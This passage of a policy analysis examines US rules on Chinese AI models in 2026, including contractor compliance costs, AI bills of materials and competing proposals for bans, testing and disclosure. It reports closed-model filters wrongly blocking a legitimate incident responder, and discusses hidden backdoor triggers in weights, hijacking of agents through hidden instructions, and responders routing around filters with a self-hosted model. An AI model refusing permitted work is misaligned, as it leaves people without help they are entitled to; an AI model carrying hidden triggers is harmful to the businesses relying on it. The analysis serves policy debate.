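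Carmakers get more help with doubtful cases than contractors do. Under the connected vehicles rule, a company can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security whether the rule prohibits a planned transaction. The Bureau aims to answer within 60 days, according to the Federal Register. Clause 52.204-30 has no such procedure, so a contractor unsure whether Nvidia's Nemotron counts as "developed using" DeepSeek can ask its contracting officer but has no right to a ruling.

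### Why a model is harder to find than a router

A model inside a product is harder to identify and track than a router, which has its maker's name on the case and stays where a technician put it. The model has no label that the customer can see, and the vendor may not mention it. Cursor, for example, didn't mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2.

Many products also use more than one model. A routing service might send easy questions to a cheap Chinese model and hard ones to Claude, so the model a product uses can change from one request to the next. DoorDash's co-founder has said the company sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi. A contractor should therefore ask a vendor to list every model the product could use and say whether the customer can block some of them.

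Self-hosted files can be just as hard to recognise. An engineer can rename a DeepSeek file "assistant-v2", and quantising it changes the hash that would otherwise identify it. The ancestry tests described earlier could still identify it, but few contractors have the staff to run them.

The government's own websites are no easier to inspect from outside. In September 2026 journalists reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations, though a visitor would have seen only a search box. Using the model didn't breach the DeepSeek order, which doesn't cover Alibaba, but it was awkward because the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

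### What the available records prove

The cheapest record is an internal list of models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends listing every base model, fine-tune and adapter, with its source, version, licence, file fingerprints, hosting location and owner. The list should cover development and test systems as well as live ones, since a company could remove a model from its product and forget the copy on a test server.

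For products from other companies, the nearest equivalent is an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's models and data. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security group OWASP. Both began as lists of ordinary software components and later added fields for AI models and training data. A contractor that collects these files from all its vendors can search them for "DeepSeek" in seconds.

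The accuracy of a bill of materials depends on the person who fills it in. For example, a vendor that builds a product on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B could list the parent model as Llama. That is true of the weights, but it hides DeepSeek's role unless the vendor also describes the training data, and either format lets the vendor leave that field empty.

A signature on a model file shows who signed it and whether it has changed since, but not who trained the model or whether its weights contain a trigger. The developer calculates a fingerprint for each file and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key, which makes the signature hard to fake. Anyone with the matching public key can then check it. A valid signature from Alibaba would show that a bank has Alibaba's exact Qwen release and not a stranger's altered copy. But a vendor could also rename Qwen and sign it as its own work,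 and that signature would be valid too.

Training on another model's outputs leaves no reliable trace in the weights, so a buyer checking for it mostly depends on the vendor's attestation, a signed statement about how it made the product. An attestation proves only what the vendor was willing to sign, so its value lies in the contract, which can make the vendor pay if the statement is false.

The General Services Administration (GSA) relies on such statements in its new terms for language models. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors can use subcontractors' attestations and existing audit material to show they chose those subcontractors carefully. Contractors remain responsible even when another company controls the model, and they may depend on that company to tell them about changes and security incidents.

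According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the GSA terms also require contractors to use systems developed and run in the United States as much as they can. Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A vendor selling a product built on Qwen would probably have to disclose any training that Alibaba did to satisfy Chinese content rules, if the vendor knew about it.

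FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors needn't pass the foreign-control requirements down for models whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models with only open weights. It is unclear what this means for a contractor that downloads Alibaba's Qwen, because the contractor has no agreement with Alibaba in which to put the requirements.

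The GSA terms apply only when the government is buying a product in which a language model is an important feature. They don't apply to the water-testing company's internal search tool, but clause 52.204-30 does if the company uses the tool for its EPA work. In that case, the company needs to know whether the tool uses DeepSeek.

No one appears to have published data on how often commercial bills of materials name the right base model. Even fairly careful vendors could leave large gaps, because each relies on information from the vendor before it. If three vendors in a row each pass on correct information 80% of the time, the final buyer receives it $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time.

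### Official cost estimates

When the government introduced clause 52.204-30, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023) put the estimated cost to the public at $105 million to $106 million a year over ten years. Divided among the roughly 94,000 companies that win federal contracts each year, that is about $1,100 each, or less if subcontractors share the cost.

The average is low partly because officials expected many companies to do little more than read the clause and search a website. They allowed two hours for each response, including time to search existing records. They also wrote the estimate before anyone had issued a FASCSA order, so they relied on experience with similar rules. They listed the costs of learning the rules, searching, disclosing and reporting, but not the cost of replacing a prohibited product.

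The Bureau of Industry and Security raised its cost estimates for the connected vehicles rule after companies objected that they were too low. According to the Federal Register, its estimate of each company's initial costs rose from $30,964–$38,554 to $56,671–$77,055, and the Bureau accepted that it had underestimated the complexity of car supply chains.

The Bureau first estimated the yearly cost at $16,133 to $80,667, then revised it to $24,200 to $48,400. It lowered the upper figure because it had dropped a plan to make companies submit bills of materials for their hardware and software. These figures cover investigating suppliers and filing declarations, but not outside research, which is usually voluntary, or rewriting Chinese software.

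Replacement can cost far more than paperwork, as the programme to remove Chinese equipment from rural American phone networks shows. Sharma recounts that Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. The work is still unfinished six years after the programme began.

Switching AI models will probably cost much less, for the reasons given earlier, but contractors have to pay for it themselves because clause 52.204-30 provides no funding like the money Congress gave the phone companies.

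### An illustrative estimate for a mid-sized contractor

The table estimates the first-year cost for the water-testing company if it finds one prohibited model. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, not survey results. Each hour of work costs $100, including overheads.

| Task | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question vendors and read their answers | 120 vendors, 1.5 hours each | 180 | $18,000 |
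| Pursue unclear answers | 30 vendors, 6 hours each | 180 | $18,000 |
| List the company's own models | One search of all systems | 100 | $10,000 |
| Check for orders, write a policy and train staff | One year | 40 | $4,000 |
| Report the prohibited product | Both reports | 20 | $2,000 |
| Replace its model | 800 hours, plus $20,000 for computing and outside tests | 800 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,320** | **$152,000** |

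Replacing the model makes up about two-thirds of the total. Doubling the number of vendors, with a quarter of them still giving unclear answers, would add $36,000, but doubling the replacement cost would add $100,000. If the company found no prohibited model, it would spend only $50,000. The clause doesn't expressly require the company to question vendors about their models, so a company that searched only its own records could spend $14,000.

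The replacement figure is also the least certain. The figure in the table applies if the company fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on its own reports and built software around it, because its engineers would have to repeat that work with a new model and test the results. If the tool is instead a hosted product whose vendor can switch models, 80 hours of testing might be enough. Replacement would then cost $8,000 and the total would fall to $60,000, most of it for questioning vendors.

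The replacement model may also cost more to run. If it costs $2 more per million tokens and the tool processes 500 million tokens a month, the company pays an extra $12,000 a year.

A contractor has little control over how many vendors it needs, but it can make replacing a model cheaper. It can keep its training data and test questions in a form that works with other models, and try a second model before it has to switch.

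### Pressure without a ban

Private companies can face some of these costs even when no rule forbids the models they use. During their 2026 investigation, House committee chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar sent letters about Chinese AI to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Such a letter carries no fine, but a House committee can follow it with a subpoena. To answer accurately, a company has to do much the same search as a federal contractor and also involve its lawyers and press office.

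In November 2026, three unnamed people described a plan within the Trump administration to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House's science and technology office had discussed it. The plan aimed to discourage companies from relying on Chinese AI without imposing restrictions that could anger American industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed the plan and called disclosure "an important step".

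The burden of reporting would depend on how officials defined "use". Airbnb could easily report the Qwen model in its customer-service agent, because it chose that model itself, but it would have much more trouble reporting every Chinese model inside the software its accountants and lawyers buy. Reporting could also bring unwelcome publicity. After news of the plan, Airbnb stressed that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

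Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would discourage the use of Chinese models through regulatory uncertainty instead of a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes him as writing that "you just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He thought officials would avoid scaring the largest cloud companies away from hosting Chinese models, because that would push start-ups to less reputable hosts.

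A source close to the government gave Axios a similar account, describing procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it could gain from the uncertainty Ball described.

Simple arithmetic suggests which companies would back off. Suppose a company saves $12,000 a year by using a Chinese model, and a ban would force it to spend $100,000 on a replacement. If $p$ is the chance of a ban in the next year, the expected cost exceeds the saving when

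$$p > \frac{12{,}000}{100{,}000} = 12\%.$$

A manager could easily believe the risk is that high after reading about sanctions and congressional letters. But a company that saves $1 million a year and faces the same replacement cost should keep the Chinese model even if it is certain a ban is coming, because it can switch when the ban arrives. Uncertainty therefore most deters the companies that use Chinese models least, except in industries such as banking, where answering a regulator's questions is an extra cost.

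Uncertainty is also a poor way to reduce specific risks. A vague threat gives a cautious company as much reason to stop self-hosting DeepSeek's weights as to stop using its API, even though only the API sends data to China. The Decoder adds that open models can help companies defend against hackers, so driving companies away from these models could create new risks.

### How the burden falls on small firms

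Small businesses make up about 65% of federal contractors, and clause 52.204-30 doesn't exempt them. The clause applies even to the government's smallest purchases, because officials reasoned that a prohibited product is just as dangerous when an agency spends little on it.

Officials expected all 61,797 small contractors to learn the rules and search SAM.gov, according to the Federal Register. They estimated that about half would have to check their supply chains after a new order, and that 927 of those, or 3%, would find something to report. They also expected 3,090 small firms to have to say in a bid that they couldn't comply, and so risk losing the contract. These estimates predate the first order, so they give little indication of how many small firms have DeepSeek in their software.

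The work doesn't shrink in proportion to the company. Suppose a contractor with 12 employees has 25 vendors, needs the same time per vendor as the water-testing company, and also gets unclear answers from a quarter of them. The vendors would take 75 hours. If its own records and policies took another 40, the inquiry would cost $11,500, or about $960 per employee. The larger company's $50,000 comes to about $170 per employee.

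A small firm also has less influence over its vendors. A software company might answer a detailed questionnaire for a customer that spends $5 million a year but only send a link to its standard terms to one that spends $5,000. If the small firm can't get a clear answer, it can accept the risk or switch to a vendor that publishes its list of models.

In its connected vehicles rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security first proposed a general authorisation for small companies, defined as those that make fewer than 1,000 vehicles or hardware units. The final rule left such authorisations to separate notices. A rule on AI models could copy this approach, but a production limit would be a poor measure of risk, because a three-person software company can put a Chinese model in thousands of offices.

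Start-ups that build their products on cheap Chinese models have more to lose than the cost of an inquiry. Nearly 200 American start-ups opposed broad restrictions in July 2026, according to TechRepublic. They argued that losing access to cheap models would raise their development costs and strengthen the large companies that sell closed ones. The start-ups have an interest in keeping those models available, but compliance costs support their point about large companies. A small contractor that can't afford to question 25 vendors has a good reason to buy everything from one large company that can answer for all its products.

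## Bans, procurement exclusions, testing and disclosure compared

Whether a rule justifies its compliance costs depends partly on what kind of rule it is. American officials, companies and researchers have discussed six kinds of rule, which would reduce different dangers.

| Instrument | Dangers it would mainly reduce | Dangers it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| General ban on Chinese models | Data sent to Chinese developers, triggers ordered by Beijing, dependence on Chinese releases | Altered copies and weaknesses of other countries' models |
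| Bans on named models | The same, for the named developers | The same, from every other Chinese developer |
| Exclusion from public purchasing and critical infrastructure | The same, in the systems covered | Everything in other private use |
| Liability for hosts | Malicious code, careless handling of data | Triggers that no host can find; anything self-hosted |
| Testing every capable model | Insecure behaviour, help for criminals | Hidden triggers, data sent to developers, dependence |
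| Disclosure | None directly, though buyers could avoid models they distrust | All of them, if buyers do nothing |

### Where the parties stand

Representative John Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in the House, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). The bill covers only federal agencies. In a July 2026 letter to DoorDash, he and Andrew Garbarino accepted that Chinese models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise. They asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" and for stronger American open models, as quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

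The seven senators who cited the removal of Huawei's equipment asked the Commerce Department to look for backdoors in Chinese open models, find out whether user data was reaching the Chinese military, and brief Congress (U.S. Senate, 2025). They did not ask for a ban either. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further in July 2026, proposing to extend the Pentagon's restrictions on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and ban contractors across the government from using them (Cotton, 2026).

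By contrast, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a statement dated 24 July, opposes "premature restrictions on open models". Its signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Twenty-five companies had signed when Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the statement on X, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and the August list also includes Amazon, DoorDash and CrowdStrike. The statement does not mention China, so signing it doesn't commit a company to defending Chinese models in particular.

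The signatories also have commercial reasons to favour open models. Nvidia benefits when more models create demand for its chips (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds.

In an article for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras argues for technology neutrality, the principle that law should treat different technologies even-handedly. He wants regulators to punish "conduct, not code", for example by prosecuting fraud and theft of trade secrets. He is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

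Anthropic did not sign the statement. Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website in July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In the same post, he asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing. OpenAI signed, and its co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

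Anonymous accounts are less favourable to both companies. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI told the newspaper, which is suing it over copyright, that open and closed models both have a role. Anthropic declined to comment. An unnamed source also told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models. These accounts don't strictly contradict the public statements, since a company can oppose a ban and lobby for something narrower, and Brockman spoke only about himself. They are also too vague to show what either company requested.

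### A general ban and bans on named models

In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. The best argument for a general ban is in Cotton's letter, although he asked for less: "Backdoors may be embedded into open weight Chinese models, and auditing produces limited assurances." If nobody can tell a sabotaged model from a clean one, and Beijing can order sabotage, then the only complete protection is to avoid every model under Beijing's power. But a ban is justified only if the risk is large enough to outweigh the loss of harmless uses, such as sorting holiday photographs with a Chinese model on an isolated computer.

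Amodei objects that a ban that applies to American businesses would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He is right about misuse, but a ban would reduce the risk that concerns Cotton, which is sabotage of the businesses themselves. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026) that a ban is impossible because the weights are freely available online. Supporters can answer that large companies would probably still obey it. A more serious problem is that a general ban would restrict a photo app as tightly as a missile designer. It would also face the legal obstacles described earlier.

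In the summer of 2026 the White House reportedly preferred bans on particular models (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). Such bans make sense if some models are much more dangerous than others and officials can identify them in time. CAISI's results suggest that some are much more dangerous, because GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. It is doubtful that officials can identify them in time, because developers release new models every few months.

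A vendor can also switch to another Chinese model. Officials could keep adding names, as Texas does, but the list would gradually resemble a general ban. It would be better to tie each ban to a published test result. The developer could then get off the list by fixing the fault, though this would work only for faults that testers can measure.

### Exclusion from public purchasing and critical infrastructure

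Restrictions on government purchasing have the widest support. Cotton argues that excluding Chinese models from contractors' work would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". He is particularly worried that defence companies write Pentagon software with Cursor, whose coding model was built on Kimi, a Chinese model. Schnapper-Casteras opposes a ban on private use but accepts that the government has "ample latitude to decline to buy particular AI products".

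A procurement exclusion assumes only that spies and saboteurs have more to gain from government systems than from ordinary businesses, which few people dispute. The best objection is that small contractors tend to end up applying the exclusion to their private work too. Officials could limit this by covering only models that handle government data or run in a delivered product, and leaving out models whose answers only helped to train another model.

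A single rule extending the exclusion to critical infrastructure is harder to justify, because the term covers banks and hospitals as well as power stations. Garbarino and Moolenaar's proposal deals with this by restricting sensitive functions instead of whole companies. An electricity company would then have to decide which functions are sensitive. Even a model that only drafts maintenance schedules could cause an outage if engineers followed a bad schedule.

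### Liability for hosts

Liability would put the risk on American companies that earn money from hosting Chinese models and have the skill to examine them. It can improve safety only if these hosts can reduce the risk they are liable for. They can check files for malicious code, keep customers' data from the developer and test how easily an agent follows hidden instructions, but they can't reliably find a backdoor's trigger.

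No official has publicly argued for the 2025 proposal that hosts guarantee a model's security. Dean W. Ball's warning, quoted in The Decoder, that start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers" applies directly to this proposal. A narrower rule could make hosts liable only for precautions they control, such as verifying files and keeping data in the United States. Large hosts could probably accept that, but customers would still bear the risk of hidden triggers in the model.

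The New York Times also reported that officials had discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers. Such a ban would affect some models more than others, because a large host needs an agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3 but can serve GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence without contacting Z.ai.

### Testing every capable model

Amodei instead proposes a rule that applies regardless of a model's country of origin: "All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing." He wants models tested before release for hacking ability, help with biological weapons and alignment problems (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). Weak models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testers would then determine whether open weights are more dangerous, rather than lawmakers assuming that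 they are.

The July statement's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they disagree with Amodei about what to assume until the results are in. They argue that openness helps outsiders find and fix faults, while he thinks broad access may help attackers more than defenders. His main example is biology, where someone might make a dangerous virus quickly but a defence would take years.

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, objects that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That reply counters the claim that testing would inevitably stifle the industry, but it doesn't address the worry that small developers would wait months for approval. Requiring tests only for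 models above a high capability threshold would exempt most of these developers.

Testing foreign models is harder. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks Beijing might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. That is plausible for biological weapons, but a government that had ordered a sabotage trigger put in a model would have no reason to help testers find it. Without China's agreement, the United States could forbid American hosts from serving untested models, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing one.

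The White House framework of August 2026 is much weaker than Amodei's proposal. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the framework is voluntary and leaves out open models, though people familiar with it said an open model could face review later if its abilities jumped. To protect the company using a model, testers would also have to measure hijacking and insecure code.

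### Disclosure

A disclosure rule would leave companies free to use Chinese models as long as they said so. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, also suggested to CNBC that the government tell companies about risks and vulnerabilities it has found. Both approaches rely on better-informed buyers making better decisions.

A label that gives only a model's nationality could mislead customers, who would see the same word, "Chinese", whether a company sent data to Alibaba or ran Qwen on an American server. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan discussed within the administration as a "name and shame" campaign. Requiring companies to state who hosts the model and who can see the data would inform customers better, but it would also give companies an easy defence, so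 the label would embarrass them less and discourage less use.

### Would users move to American open models?

Cotton's demand signal depends on companies that leave Chinese models finding suitable American ones. Candidates now include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. In July, Axios called powerful American alternatives "limited at best", and CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Both judgements predate Muse Glimmer, released in August. But in October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, whose users are price-conscious, were all Chinese.

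*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the House committees' November report, in which Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker all said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese ones. Airbnb also complained that closed models offered "limited flexibility". A company that has fine-tuned Qwen on its own data therefore can't simply replace it with a closed American model, even if it can afford the price.

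Many companies would switch to an American open model without a ban if it were equally good and cheap. If none is, a ban makes them use a worse or more expensive model. Cotton could reply that companies ignore the security risks their choices create for the country, so the market undervalues American models. That would justify some pressure to switch, but the pressure would be much less expensive if the American alternatives were built first. Cotton and the House committees both want to support American open models, and Uren considers this the committees' best recommendation.

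Restrictions can also move users towards Chinese models. Five Democratic senators argued in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter that the government's unpredictable limits on American models encourage companies to adopt Chinese ones. According to CyberScoop, they noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory already on the Entity List nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls. One share price is weak evidence, because the period also included a major Chinese model release. But the senators' reasoning is sound for foreign customers, who had just seen two American models become unavailable overnight.

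### Would a restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models without offering supervised alternatives moves their use to places where nobody can monitor it. Employees would run models secretly, and companies would turn to hosts abroad. He expects more use to remain visible if users are offered alternatives such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud.

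His evidence is indirect, because neither of his examples compares use of a model before and after a government restricted it. The first is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls. It shows that people evade controls on scarce hardware, and model files are even easier to move. The second is a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey combines suspicion with proof and counts an organisation with one disobedient employee the same as one with thousands. It also concerns employers' rules about public tools, which carry lighter penalties than a federal ban on models.

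Even if some use goes underground, total risk may still fall. Suppose a fraction $h$ of users continue secretly after a ban, and secret use is $k$ times as risky as open use. The ban increases the total risk only if

$$hk > 1.$$

If 20% of companies continued, their use would have to become more than five times as risky to cancel the benefit of the other 80% stopping. Gomes's evidence gives no estimate of $h$ or $k$. Gartner's 69% can't be used for $h$ because it is a share of organisations where somebody broke a rule.

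The answer could depend on the type of danger. If a start-up lost its American host and moved to a Chinese API, its data risk could rise from almost zero to very high, so $k$ would be very large. A trigger in the weights would be the same on either server, although a company hiding its use of the model might also skip the usual security checks. The displacement argument is therefore strongest against restrictions on reputable hosts and weakest against keeping Chinese models out of a few closely managed government networks.

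### Do defenders need these models?

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in is the main example for people who say that defenders need open models. Its security team first sent the attack logs to closed models, which the newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that such filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

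The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This avoided the filters and kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials mentioned in the logs inside the company. SC Media reports that the team advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident happens.

This is good evidence that an investigator can need a capable self-hosted model at short notice, but much weaker evidence that the model has to be Chinese. An equally capable American open model would have had the same advantages. Closed providers could also offer verified security teams a version with fewer filters, though the logs would still leave the company. Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an interest in the lesson, even if its account of the blocked requests is straightforward.

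A ban without an exception for security work would have made this response to the intrusion illegal. S. 765, the Senate's DeepSeek bill, contains such an exception. The exception would have to authorise the work in advance, because a company can't wait for a permit while an intruder is in its network. Garbarino and Moolenaar are also investigating whether defenders have to choose between restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

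### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Independent tests could compare the newest American and Chinese open models on the tasks companies use them for. Researchers could measure how hidden use changes after a restriction, perhaps starting with the federal agencies that had to remove DeepSeek. A scanner that reliably found triggers would greatly weaken the case for treating every Chinese model as suspect.

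Other disputes would remain, because they concern how much to pay for protection against something nobody has yet seen. In simple terms, a restriction is worthwhile if

$$pL > C,$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of the harm it would prevent, $L$ is the loss if that harm happens, and $C$ is the restriction's yearly cost. If the loss would be $200 billion and the restriction costs $2 billion a year, it pays for itself when $p$ is above 1%. These figures are invented, but the difficulty is real: nobody can currently show whether the chance of sabotage through a Chinese model is 0.1% or 5%.

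The House committees warned that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, so a clean result does little to reassure them. Uren replies that evaluations might miss problems in any AI system, and that companies should guard against this wherever a model comes from. He points to DoorDash, which treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and verifies the model's files. The committees see Beijing's power over a developer as enough reason to require extra caution before anyone has found a fault, while Schnapper-Casteras would wait for wrongdoing and punish it.

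They also disagree about who should bear the harm when officials misjudge a model. Restricting harmless models immediately raises prices for start-ups, which the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies called a "tax on intelligence" in a letter quoted by the Atlantic Council. Leaving a sabotaged model in use could harm people such as a power company's customers, who didn't choose the model and saved no money from it.
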